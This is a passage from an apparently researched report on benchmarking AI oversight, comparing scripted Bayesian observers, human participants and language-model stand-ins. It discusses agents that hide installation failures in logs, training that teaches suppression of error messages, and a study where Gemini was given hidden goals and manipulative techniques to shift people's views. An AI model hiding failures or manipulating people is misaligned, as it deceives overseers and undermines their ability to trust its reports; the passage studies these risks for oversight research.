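Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, tested the idea with animations of a student looking for lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) share two parking spots, so at least one is always missing. In one animation, the student can see the Korean truck from his office. He walks past it and around a building, finds the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one. Participants judged that he wanted Mexican food most and had expected to find that truck behind the building. The Mexican truck never appears, so a rule such as "people want whatever they walk towards" can't produce this answer.

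Sixteen people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 scenarios of this kind. The model's predictions correlated with their average ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. For beliefs, a simplified version of the model that assumed the student already knew where every truck was had a correlation of only −0.02, and another that ignored the effort of walking had a correlation of only 0.10.

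A belief benchmark depends on the 0.78, which a simple heuristic nearly matched. The heuristic, tested by Baker and colleagues, converts the direction of movement straight into ratings, and it reached 0.77 on beliefs. They point out that its predictions bunch into two clusters and that it did much worse on desires, at 0.62. Even so, the belief ratings alone can't show whether people were doing something like Bayesian inference or using a shortcut.

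A second experiment separates those possibilities better. Its participants were also closer to being overseers, who have to infer hidden facts from what an agent does. The researchers showed 176 people the agent's path but not the locations of three food carts, and asked how likely each of six possible arrangements was. The model's correlation with the average answers was 0.91, compared with 0.61 for a motion heuristic fitted to the new task.

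Both experiments made the task easier than an overseer's usually is. In the second, the researchers told participants which food the agent preferred and that it would search until it found the best open cart, so everyone started with an accurate policy prior. In the first, the display marked what the agent could see at each step. Baker and colleagues also left out five of the original 78 scenarios because the movements didn't fit a rational agent, and an AI system's behavior may well not fit one either. The model also doesn't account for agents that act with an audience in mind, but training can teach an AI system to suppress an error message because of how the log will look to its reader.

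Baker and colleagues suggest that people may expect others to act rationally even in settings where they don't. An overseer who expected the same of an AI agent might see a purpose in a mistake. Overseers often read a log afterwards instead of watching the agent work. *Mental state inference from indirect evidence through Bayesian event reconstruction*, by Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, proposes a model for this kind of situation, in which people infer someone's state of mind from the traces they left, such as an open door that suggests a hurried exit.

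### Errors in updating

A high correlation shows that people's judgements rise and fall with the model's, but their probabilities could still be consistently too high or too low. To check this, researchers use tasks with a known right answer. A typical task uses two bags of coloured chips, one 75% red and the other 25% red. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws a red chip. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it came from the mostly red bag is 75%, a figure known as the signal's diagnosticity. People usually give a lower number, which is called under-inference, or under-reaction.

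Benjamin's 2019 review of errors in probabilistic reasoning describes under-inference as by far the dominant direction of bias. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, argue that this conclusion reflects the signals researchers chose. Benjamin lists over 500 treatments from inference experiments in 21 papers, none of which used a signal with a diagnosticity below 60%. Augenblick and colleagues showed 500 people signals of 16 different strengths, including much weaker ones. People under-reacted to signals above about 67% and over-reacted to those below 60%. They treated very weak signals as if they were twice as strong.

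A short formula fits the results:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

Strength here is the natural logarithm of the odds, so a signal with diagnosticity p has strength ln(p/(1 − p)). Because the exponent is less than 1, the formula implies over-reaction to signals with a diagnosticity below about 64% and under-reaction to signals above it. The table shows what the formula implies for someone who starts at 50%, and the loss on the logarithmic score if the signal points the wrong way.

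| Diagnosticity, and a Bayesian's belief | Belief implied by the formula | Bayesian's loss if misled (bits) | Loss implied by the formula (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 52% | 1.03 | 1.06 |
| 60% | 61% | 1.32 | 1.35 |
| 75% | 72% | 2.00 | 1.84 |
| 90% | 83% | 3.32 | 2.57 |
| 95% | 88% | 4.32 | 3.07 |

If real overseers follow this pattern, a scripted observer will overstate the harm from a single piece of strong but misleading evidence (by 1.25 bits in the bottom row) and slightly understate the harm from weak evidence.

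The pattern could also change a ranking. Suppose one agent reports a single test with a diagnosticity of 95%, and another posts six independent progress notes, each with a diagnosticity of 60%. If all the signals point to success, a Bayesian is 95% sure of the first agent's work and 92% sure of the second's. Someone who misjudged each signal according to the formula, but combined them correctly, would be 88% sure of the first and 93% sure of the second. But people may not combine the notes correctly. In a further treatment, Augenblick and colleagues found that people under-react to the number of signals, which would make the six notes less persuasive. The two errors work in opposite directions here, and a benchmark's designers would have to test people on the actual reports to find out which is larger.

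Overseers often decide what to check as well as how to interpret it. When participants could buy up to three signals, they bought more weak ones and fewer strong ones than would have maximized their earnings. A scripted observer that receives a fixed set of observations can't make this mistake.

Participants who scored lower on a test of cognitive reflection over-reacted more to weak signals and under-reacted more to strong ones. Both errors shrank as people gained experience in the experiment. These results mildly support using a scripted observer to represent trained specialists, though practice on an abstract guessing task is very different from experience in reading software logs.

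Another common error is base-rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to what one believed beforehand. A simple way to model it is to raise the prior odds to a power below 1 before multiplying by the strength of the new evidence. Suppose an overseer is 90% sure that an agent's work is sound, which is odds of 9 to 1, and then sees evidence that is twice as likely if the work is sound as if it isn't. Bayes' rule gives odds of 18 to 1, or about 95%. If the overseer uses only the square root of the prior odds, the result is 3 × 2 = 6 to 1, or about 86%, so the overseer becomes less confident after seeing favourable evidence. Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (*Base-Rate Neglect*, 2019) note that this can happen, and that base-rate neglect can make people over-react to news while leaving their beliefs too moderate on average.

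It might seem easy to build these errors into the script by replacing Bayes' rule with a formula fitted to people. The difficulty is that the errors are not stable. As Bordalo and colleagues, in *How People Use Statistics*, point out, people under-react to a signal in some problems and over-react in others, and their mistakes even change between versions of the same problem. This happens although the problems state all the numbers needed for the right answer. A formula fitted to bags of chips may therefore fail on installation logs, and one fitted to installation logs may fail when the layout changes. (Whether language models make the same errors is a separate question.)

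### A test that needs no right answer

Outside the laboratory, the exact strength of a piece of evidence is usually unknown, so it's hard to tell whether someone has over-reacted to it. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, avoid this problem with a test that requires only a record of the probabilities a person assigns over time to the answer to a yes-or-no question. The idea is that someone who keeps changing their mind for good reasons should, on average, be getting closer to certainty.

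The test compares two quantities. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in belief. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the current probability, so it is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a Bayesian with an accurate prior and an accurate understanding of the evidence,

expected movement = expected fall in p(1 − p)

Let p be a Bayesian's current belief and q the next one. The expected value of q is p, because anyone who expected to become more confident should already be more confident. The expected value of (q − p)² is therefore the expected value of q² minus p². The expected fall in uncertainty, p(1 − p) minus the expected value of q(1 − q), comes to the same amount. The two quantities are equal at every step, so their totals over all steps are equal too.

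For example, take a prior of 0.7 that moves to 0.959 with probability 0.73 and to 0 with probability 0.27, as in the installation example when the agent hides one failure in ten:

movement = 0.73 × (0.959 − 0.7)² + 0.27 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.049 + 0.132 = 0.181

fall in uncertainty = 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.73 × 0.959 × 0.041 = 0.210 − 0.029 = 0.181

People who over-react to evidence or neglect base rates generally change their beliefs too much for the certainty they gain. Those who under-react or give too much weight to their existing view change their beliefs too little. Augenblick and Rabin treat overweighting one's existing view as a form of confirmation bias.

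Between 2011 and 2014, 3,408 volunteers forecast 291 geopolitical events. Their beliefs moved 20% more than a Bayesian's should, given how much uncertainty was resolved. Forecasters whose beliefs moved a lot on one event tended to do the same on others, which suggests a lasting difference between people. Prices on Betfair, a betting exchange, came much closer to the Bayesian standard, moving about 5% too much.

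The strength of the evidence may explain the apparent conflict between the excess movement among forecasters and the under-reaction that Benjamin found in laboratory studies. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler ran a related test on sports betting and S&P 500 share index options. In both markets, prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and each day's news provided little information about it. Closer to the outcome, when news was more informative, the excess disappeared or reversed. For the options, this happened roughly two weeks before expiry. Market prices also reflect traders' attitudes to risk, so they are only indirect evidence of what any individual believes.

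Programs can fail the test too. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to an algorithm that estimates each team's chance of winning during a baseball game, and found about 7% too little movement. A scripted observer can fail by much more if its policy prior is wrong. Suppose the observer in the worked example faces an agent that hides every failure. Its belief then rises from 0.7 to 0.959 every time, so its movement is 0.067 while its uncertainty falls by 0.171. The observer applies Bayes' rule correctly but still becomes far too certain for the amount its belief has moved. Designers could use the test to check the policy prior, although they couldn't tell from a failure which assumption was wrong.

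The test has other limitations. It can't detect errors in a first move from exactly 50%, because movement and the fall in uncertainty are then equal whatever the new belief is. Large random errors in people's reports add movement and can look like over-reaction. The test also measures something different from calibration. Augenblick and Rabin describe a person who forgets everything except the latest signal. That person is well calibrated, because each report is right given that signal, but their beliefs swing back and forth without settling. A study that records participants' beliefs several times in each episode can check for both poor calibration and excess movement.

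### Trained stand-ins compared with people

The studies so far compare people with a formula. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) instead trains programs to do a participant's job and checks their results against people's. The paper evaluates explanations of machine-learning models, such as scores showing how much each input contributed to a prediction. Testing the many ways of producing such explanations on people is expensive. The paper's method, SimEvals, trains a separate program for each type of explanation. Each program receives the same information a participant would and learns from labelled examples to answer the same question. If it scores well on new examples, the explanation contains useful information for that task.

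The researchers applied the method to three tasks. In one, the user predicts a model's output, and the program's results were compared with those of an earlier human study. For the other two, the researchers recruited their own participants, 20 for each explanation setting. Each person answered 15 practice questions with feedback and then 15 test questions without it. The table compares their test scores with those of the most extensively trained program or, in the second task, the program that received the most data points per question. LIME and SHAP assign importance scores to a model's inputs, and a GAM is a model that adds up a separate contribution from each input.

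| Task | Information provided | Program's accuracy | People's accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would raising one input raise the model's output? | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% ± 12.4 |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% ± 6.1 |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% ± 7.2 |
| | No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% ± 5.6 |
| Did the training data contain a particular error? | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% ± 11.5 |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% ± 7.2 |
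| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% ± 5.4 |
| | Model's predictions only | 67.3% | 40.7% ± 5.2 |

SimEvals correctly identified the explanations that helped people most. LIME came first in the upper task, and SHAP and GAM were well ahead in the lower one. The smaller differences SimEvals predicted did not match people's results. In the upper task, people's scores ranked the bottom three settings in the reverse of the program's order, although with 20 people in each setting, none of the differences among those three was statistically significant.

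The program's absolute scores did not carry over to people either. The program was almost perfect with LIME on the upper task, while people got nearly a third of the answers wrong. Chen, Johnson and colleagues warn against treating the program's accuracy as a measure of how useful an explanation is to people, and say that small differences between explanations may not generalise. They recommend using the method to choose which explanations to test on people, not to replace those tests.

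The program also had an advantage over people, because training on enough correct answers can teach it not to misread SHAP scores. A positive score doesn't necessarily mean that raising the input will raise the model's output, but a person could easily read it that way. Testing with the program can therefore show that an explanation gives too little information, but not that it misleads people. Participants with SHAP did score below 50%, which would fit such a misreading, but so did participants in the other task who saw no explanation, so these results alone don't establish that people misread SHAP.

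In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies of explanations and listed simulated evaluation as a possible way to save money. They cautioned that automated measures are not guaranteed to reflect people's preferences, and cited an estimate that only about 20% of projects evaluating explanations involve human subjects. Most of the field therefore has little human data to check a simulation against.

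Carroll and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, studied how well AI agents work with people in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and score points by delivering soup. They trained some agents without human data, by having them play with copies of themselves or with other agents in training, and trained others to play with a model that imitated recorded human play. The first group did very well with partners like themselves, but much worse than the second group when paired with the human model. A study with real people found the same pattern, though it was weaker. An agent trained only with skilled copies of itself can come to rely on habits that a human partner doesn't share.

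Later work showed that training an agent to cooperate with people doesn't always require human data. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse and colleagues (2021) trained an agent with a varied set of artificial partners, including early, unskilled versions of them. It did better with people than agents trained by self-play or with an imitation of human play. A single idealised partner, however, is a poor substitute for people. Both this study and the earlier one measured points in a shared task, not beliefs, so they only suggest that testing a system against several scripted observers, with different priors and degrees of skill, is better than relying on one perfect Bayesian.

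### Which results should carry over?

Results from scripted observers are most likely to hold for real overseers when the results concern what information was available. If an agent's successful and failed runs produce identical logs, nobody can use the logs to tell them apart, however careful or experienced. A person might still find out whether a run succeeded in another way, such as by trying to open the software, so the conclusion applies only to the sources of information the designers included.

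The opposite inference is much less safe, because evidence that a program can use may be useless to a person, as the participants who struggled with LIME show. Suppose one agent reports a failed installation in the first line of its log, and another reports it in line 4,000 of an otherwise routine log. A scripted observer that processes every line reaches the same belief from both logs, so the two agents get the same score. A busy overseer would probably notice the first report and miss the second. In the study of errors in training data, the program could process 1,000 data points for each question, but the researchers had to combine them into charts before showing them to people.

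The standard script also leaves out fatigue and effort. The observer treats the two-hundredth log of the day exactly like the first, and there is no penalty for reading. Designers could add a penalty for each line read, much as the simulated person in the kitchen experiments loses a point for each action, or make the observer more likely to miss a line as the day goes on. But they would need human data to set those numbers, and Bordalo's evidence of instability suggests that numbers taken from one format may not suit another.

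The policy prior already represents trust in part, but a script responds only to the features its designers chose. A confident tone or a neatly formatted summary may change how much a person trusts an agent, and a script that uses only the facts in a report will ignore both. A benchmark can still vary the parts it does represent. If one agent scores worse than another with trusting observers, suspicious observers, and observers that under-react or neglect base rates, the ranking doesn't depend on one theory of how people update. Varying the observers in these ways doesn't help with the log that mentions the failure in line 4,000, because all of them would have read it to the end.

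## What do studies with human participants show, and what do they cost?

Human participants overlook lines in a log, trust a confident tone and get tired, so researchers who recruit them don't have to script these weaknesses. But the researchers have to pay the participants and recruit enough of them to distinguish a system's effect from the ordinary variation between people. Two recent sets of experiments come fairly close to an overseer's situation. One measured how far an AI could change people's minds, and the other tested how well people can check an AI's answers.

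### An experiment with 10,101 people

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments that Google DeepMind ran with its Gemini 3 Pro model. They covered public policy, finance and health, each in the UK, the US and India. Participants first answered a question on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how strongly they supported a policy or how they would divide money between a safe fund and a risky one. About a third of them then read information cards, and the rest chatted with the model for at least five exchanges. Afterwards they answered the question again and could act on their view, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

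In every chat, the model had a hidden goal of moving the participant towards one side. Under "explicit steering", it was instructed to use particular manipulative techniques. Under "non-explicit steering", it was given only the goal and told not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation. The cards were also one-sided, so the experiments compare biased chats with biased cards and can't show how far either moves people compared with balanced information.

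The researchers turned the scale into two yes-or-no outcomes. People who started neutral or leaning towards the model's side counted as "strengthened" if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for instance from 60 to 80. People who started on the other side counted as "switched" if they crossed the midpoint. The table gives the share of people with each outcome, calculated from the published counts.

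| Domain and outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: view strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated from bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: view strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: invested extra bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: view strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
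| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial from bonus | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The largest effect was in finance, where explicit steering strengthened the views of 49% of people, compared with 17% for the cards. Akbulut and colleagues report this as an odds ratio of 4.76, with a 95% interval of 3.65 to 6.21. The odds ratio is larger than the ratio of the two percentages because odds are the number of people who changed divided by the number who didn't. For switching sides on policy, the odds ratios were 2.10 with explicit steering and 1.83 without it. Effects on what people did with their money were smaller. The odds ratio for investing the extra bonus was 1.52 under explicit steering, and for donations it was 1.25, with an interval that just included 1, the value for no effect.

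In health, the model under non-explicit steering strengthened fewer views than the cards did. Participants found the health chatbot repetitive and less helpful than the others, but the cards may also partly explain the result. The health cards looked like reviews from a focus group and changed more minds than the cards in the other domains. The measured effect therefore depends on the baseline as well as the system, as it does with a scripted observer.

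These outcomes don't measure whether people ended up with true beliefs. The policies were matters of opinion, and the researchers invented the funds and the supplements. Some participants may have changed their minds because they heard a good argument, which is why the researchers call the outcome "persuasive" rather than "manipulative" efficacy. A benchmark for overseers could use the same design, but only with questions that have right answers.

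### Do manipulative techniques predict belief change?

Akbulut and colleagues also measured how often the model used eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. In the policy experiments, 30.3% of its responses contained at least one cue under explicit steering, compared with 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Yet similar shares of opponents switched sides in the two conditions (49% and 46%). The researchers conclude that the frequency of manipulative cues does not consistently predict how many people change their beliefs.

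The policy result rules out a large benefit from the extra cues, but not a modest one. The published counts give a 95% interval for the difference in switching that runs from about 2 percentage points in favour of non-explicit steering to about 10 in favour of explicit steering. Explicit steering had a clear advantage in health, where 55% of people switched sides, compared with 41% under non-explicit steering. The researchers counted cues only in the policy experiments, so they can't tell whether cues caused the difference in health.

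In the policy conversations, people were less likely to move towards the model's side when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it maligned other groups or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. The researchers did not correct these correlations for the number of comparisons they made, and the correlations don't establish cause. If the model appealed to fear mainly with people who were already resisting it, those appeals would look ineffective even if they worked.

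A language-model judge counted the cues. It was 94.8% accurate on clear cases labelled by outside experts, but it matched human raters only 57.3% of the time on a harder set of responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. Human raters also disagreed with each other on the harder set. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, experts scored −0.046 with non-experts and 0.15 with the judge. Random counting errors would make any real link between cues and belief change look weaker.

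### Checking an AI's answers

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked participants to decide whether to accept an AI's answer, a task closer to an overseer's. Each question had two possible answers and came from contract law, evidence law, medicine or Lojban, an invented language. The researchers chose these subjects because few participants would already know the answers. They told participants that the AI was usually but not always right, so everyone started with a similar and fairly accurate policy prior.

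In the first study, 192 paid participants recruited through the website Prolific answered four questions each. They gave a probability for each answer, chatted with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, and then gave a second probability. Participants were right 55% of the time before the chat and 71% afterwards (95% interval 68% to 74%). The model had answered three of the four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly, so participants would have scored 75% by copying those answers.

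Participants gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's direct answer was wrong. In 20 of those 72 cases the model had supported the right answer during the chat, and in 40 the participant had drawn out contradictions, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Half of the participants had also read arguments the model had written for each of the two answers. They were more accurate than the other participants when the model was wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall, and their probabilities had a larger average squared error (0.376 compared with 0.329).

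For the second study, the researchers wanted more committed participants, so they hired 106 freelancers in the UK through Upwork, an online marketplace, after trying them out on a short version of the task. Each freelancer answered 48 questions over several weeks. For every question, they read GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to check, which GPT-4 had written. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, and participants' final answers were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it.

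Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 to 6 in the main groups. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, better than all 106 people in the main study, while another two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern suggests that seeing the AI's answer moves people's accuracy closer to the AI's.

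Participants in the main study were more confident in the AI's answer after doing their research than before, even when that answer was wrong. Someone who interprets evidence correctly should, on average, become less confident in a wrong answer as they learn more. Recchia and colleagues think participants may have treated support for any of the AI's claims as support for its conclusion. This would be confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Alternatively, the available sources may have misled both the AI and the participants on some questions. If confirmation bias is the explanation, a scripted Bayesian observer would recover from a wrong answer more easily than a real overseer.

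An earlier study, by Bowman and colleagues in 2022, was more encouraging: people working with a model did better than either people or the model alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found signs that, on factual questions, participants had answered what they already knew and relied on the model for the rest. That strategy works only when people know things the model doesn't, which is less common with newer models.

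### How many people does a study need?

The number of participants a study needs depends on how much people differ and how small an effect the researchers want to detect. As an illustration, suppose that beliefs on a 0 to 100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two groups, and they use the usual 5% test of statistical significance. The required number is

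people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / shift in belief)²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% test and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For a 5-point shift, this gives 2 × 7.84 × 25, or about 392 people per group. A 2-point shift requires about 2,450 people per group.

The cost of a study with human participants depends mainly on how long each person takes. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, paid 3,242 people on Prolific £0.75 each for a short survey, a rate of £9 an hour. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, paid $1.25 for five minutes, or $15 an hour. Recchia and colleagues paid £18.16 in their first study for a session of about 65 minutes, including the tutorial and the final tests.

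Paying two groups of 392 participants comes to £588 at £0.75 per person and about £14,200 at £18.16 per person. For two groups of 2,450, the totals are about £3,700 and £89,000. These figures exclude platform fees and the researchers' time. The higher rate is probably the better guide for a benchmark, since five minutes is not long enough to read much of an agent's log.

Comparing many systems costs more. Detecting a 2-point difference between any two of twelve systems would take 29,400 people and cost about £534,000 at the higher rate. Each new system would need another 2,450 people.

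Asking for people's beliefs beforehand can reduce the number of participants needed. If their first and last answers correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the first answer cuts the sample from 392 people per group to about 200. But the first question can also change what people notice. Someone who has just estimated the chance that an agent will open every file is more likely to check whether it did.

Asking each person about many episodes also helps. The Upwork study needed only 106 people for a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of four correct answers, because each person's score was an average over 48 questions. Its results varied about three times as much between questions as between people (standard deviations of 0.85 and 0.29 on the log-odds scale), so a benchmark with similar variation might gain more from adding episodes than from adding participants.

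Keeping people for that long is expensive, though. Recchia and colleagues paid the first 67 freelancers at least $840 each. The other 39 received $860 each, plus $15 for each correct answer. The total for all 106 was at least $89,820 before bonuses.

### How well do participants represent real overseers?

*Beyond Static AI Evaluations* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 21 studies of people interacting with AI systems and found that few had targeted a specific population or otherwise justified their choice of participants. But a benchmark of oversight concerns a specific population, such as the engineers who approve an agent's code, and online workers may not represent them well.

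Recchia and colleagues deliberately chose unfamiliar topics to imitate an overseer who knows less than the AI, so their results are less informative about overseers who know the topic well. A contract lawyer might immediately spot an error that a freelancer would miss after 20 minutes of searching. A more senior overseer with less time might not look for it at all.

Participants in the Upwork study also did no better than the AI, which suggests that better pay and more time don't solve the problem by themselves. Small details of the design may matter too. Among the first 67 freelancers, those who received the AI's list of points to check did slightly worse than the others (72% correct compared with 74%). That gap disappeared among the last 39, who had a bonus for correct answers and slightly different instructions, but this group was small, so the change could be chance. Participants could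 also pass the job to someone else, and at least one did.

Even several weeks is short compared with the many months an overseer may have at work to learn how a system tends to behave. Participants in the DeepMind study also had little at stake, since they could lose only a few pounds or dollars of their bonus. An overseer responsible for a product launch has more reason to be careful, but may also be under more pressure to approve the work.

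Results from one country may not apply in another. Akbulut and colleagues compared India with the UK and the US on every outcome and found significant differences in 22 of the 24 comparisons. Indian participants' views on policy and health strengthened less often than those of British and American participants, but Indian participants were more likely to act on those views, for example by donating. A benchmark that measured only beliefs could therefore rank the countries differently from one that measured actions. However, these comparisons combined people who used the model with people who read cards, so they don't show that the model's advantage over the cards differed between countries.

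### Language models in online panels

Some participants hand their task to a language model, so a benchmark may measure the model's beliefs instead of a person's. In a 2025 paper, the political scientist Sean Westwood described a program that could complete surveys by itself. He wrote in the abstract, reproduced in the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent answer comes from a human.

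Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that this treats several problems as one. Asking a chatbot for help with an answer is easy, and so is giving a program a link to a survey. It is much harder for a program to keep an account on a recruitment platform and complete one study after another undetected, which they say Westwood did not test. The journal that had published his paper rejected their reply. One co-author of the reply works for Prolific and another used to advise the company.

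Fully automated participants seem to be rare on most platforms so far. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a Prolific-funded study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not written by a human, compared with about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online tasks. Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial interest in the result and has not let outside researchers test its detection tool. Human fraud is also a problem. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports research in which apparent bots turned out to be people in other countries who spoke little English and wanted the payment.

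Estimates of how many participants use a chatbot for help vary widely. A study cited in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) found that about a third of Prolific respondents in summer 2024 reported using language models for open-ended questions. In surveys from July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin suspected fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific of doing so, but more than 80% on Mechanical Turk. They based these suspicions mainly on behaviour such as copying and pasting, and could not confirm them.

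The most direct evidence on how often online participants use AI comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers against their records of 712,930 submissions. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, but it had contributed to only 1% of submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of those. Actual AI use could be higher, because most of the workers also used other AI services, which the researchers couldn't see.

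A study of oversight would probably have more AI help than the 1% average. Sehgal and colleagues found that AI help was more common in longer and better-paid studies, and an hour of reading agents' logs would be both. Workers also had little reason to stop, because researchers paid them for 99.6% of the submissions they had help with, including all 60 where the instructions clearly prohibited AI and the researchers had decided whether to pay.

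How much AI help distorts results depends on the study. Sehgal and colleagues cite one simulation in which AI help with 10% of responses reduced an effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations. In the sample-size illustration, the same proportional loss would reduce a 5-point shift to 4.5 points and raise the requirement from 392 people per group to about 484. In another simulation they cite, AI help with 4.4% of responses made an estimate 2.3 percentage points too high, an error that a larger sample would not correct.

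Automation may also become more common as it gets cheaper. Rilla and colleagues had nine AI agents complete the same survey as their human participants. Each survey cost only the electricity for agents running on a local computer, and up to $1.81 for commercial agents. No single check caught all nine agents, but their written answers differed from people's far more than their ratings or timing did. A benchmark that records only a probability would miss this difference, so it would be worth asking participants to explain their answer in a sentence or two.

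However, a strict ban on AI could make the participants less realistic. If real overseers use a language model to summarise long logs, a participant who does the same may represent them better than one who reads every line. Researchers could instead provide a particular tool and record how participants use it, so that they at least know what kind of overseer they are measuring.

### Limits on misleading people

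Researchers measuring the harm from false beliefs can't ethically let serious harm happen, so Akbulut and colleagues used small apparent losses as an indicator of larger risks. Participants thought they were making real donations or investments, but the charities and funds did not exist, and the researchers barred participants from leaving the browser window so that they couldn't check. A DeepMind ethics committee, chaired by independent academics, supervised the work. Afterwards, participants had to go through an explanation of the experiment and take a quiz on it.

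Such an explanation is necessary, but it makes people less suitable for later tests. Someone who has just learned that a chatbot had a hidden goal will probably be more suspicious of the next one, which changes their policy prior. A benchmark that needs unsuspecting observers therefore has to keep recruiting new people.

Recchia and colleagues avoided most of these problems by using mistakes that the models had made on their own and by warning participants to expect some. The same approach would work for an agent that overlooks a file and mistakenly reports that its review is complete. It is less suitable for an agent that has learned to hide its failures, because the warning might make participants look for them.

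Language models can replace people in tests too aggressive for human participants. Akbulut and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro talk to language models playing participants in the policy experiment. Under explicit steering, 64.5% of its responses contained a manipulative cue, compared with 30.3% in conversations with people. Under non-explicit steering, the figures were 22.3% and 8.8%. The researchers think this is probably because simulated participants converse differently from real ones. If so, replacing the people changed how Gemini behaved before anyone measured the simulated participants' beliefs.

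## How well do language models imitate people's beliefs and judgements?

Akbulut and colleagues used simulated participants to study how Gemini behaves. Using simulated participants as observers is more demanding, because their beliefs have to change as real people's would. So far, language models match people's average answers better than their individual ones, and simulated customers are more cooperative than real people. As judges, language models are more dependable when they answer specific questions than when they give general impressions of quality.

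### Simulated participants changing their minds

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of the observer role. It paired 391 people in the UK with simulated copies of themselves. The participants rated a statement on each of three topics (universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs) on a five-point scale from −2 ("strongly disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree"). They then read three Reddit comments on each topic, rated the statement again, and ranked the comments by how convincing they were.

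For each person, six language models received the same statements and comments, the person's first rating, their familiarity with the topic, their demographic details and their answers to a short personality test. The models then had to give the person's second rating and ranking. The table shows the results for the second rating.

| Model | Average difference (person minus simulation) | Average size of the error |
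|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.02 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.12 | 0.90 |

Only Llama's average difference was statistically significant once the researchers allowed for testing six models. GPT-5-Mini had the smallest average difference because its overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. Its errors were the second largest, and it missed the typical person by most of a step on the scale.

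Most of the models gave too many neutral final ratings and too few extreme ones. They also changed their ratings more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. Pohl and colleagues suggest that a model trained to follow instructions may treat a question about changing one's mind as a prompt to do so, though they did not test this. They also cite an experiment on taking advice, in which models moved towards the advice far more readily than people did. In a benchmark, simulated participants with these biases would exaggerate how many overseers a report influences and understate how much it influences each of them.

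The remaining bias concerns which arguments people find convincing. The researchers measured agreement between each person's ranking and the model's on a scale from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order), and every model averaged between −0.04 and 0.02. People disagreed so much about the comments that one person's ranking might not have predicted another's either, so these scores count less against the models than they seem to. The clearer failure is that the models ranked the comments in much the same order whichever person they were imitating.

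Wording affected some models differently from people. Half of the participants saw each statement in a negated form, such as "There should be no Universal Basic Income". Reading the comments lowered people's support for a basic income by similar amounts under the two wordings (0.43 and 0.36 points). Among Gemini's simulated participants, support fell by 0.54 points under the positive wording and 0.05 under the negative one. The belief effect measured in a benchmark might therefore depend on whether simulated participants are asked if an agent "completed the review" or if it "left the review incomplete".

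### The need for a real starting belief

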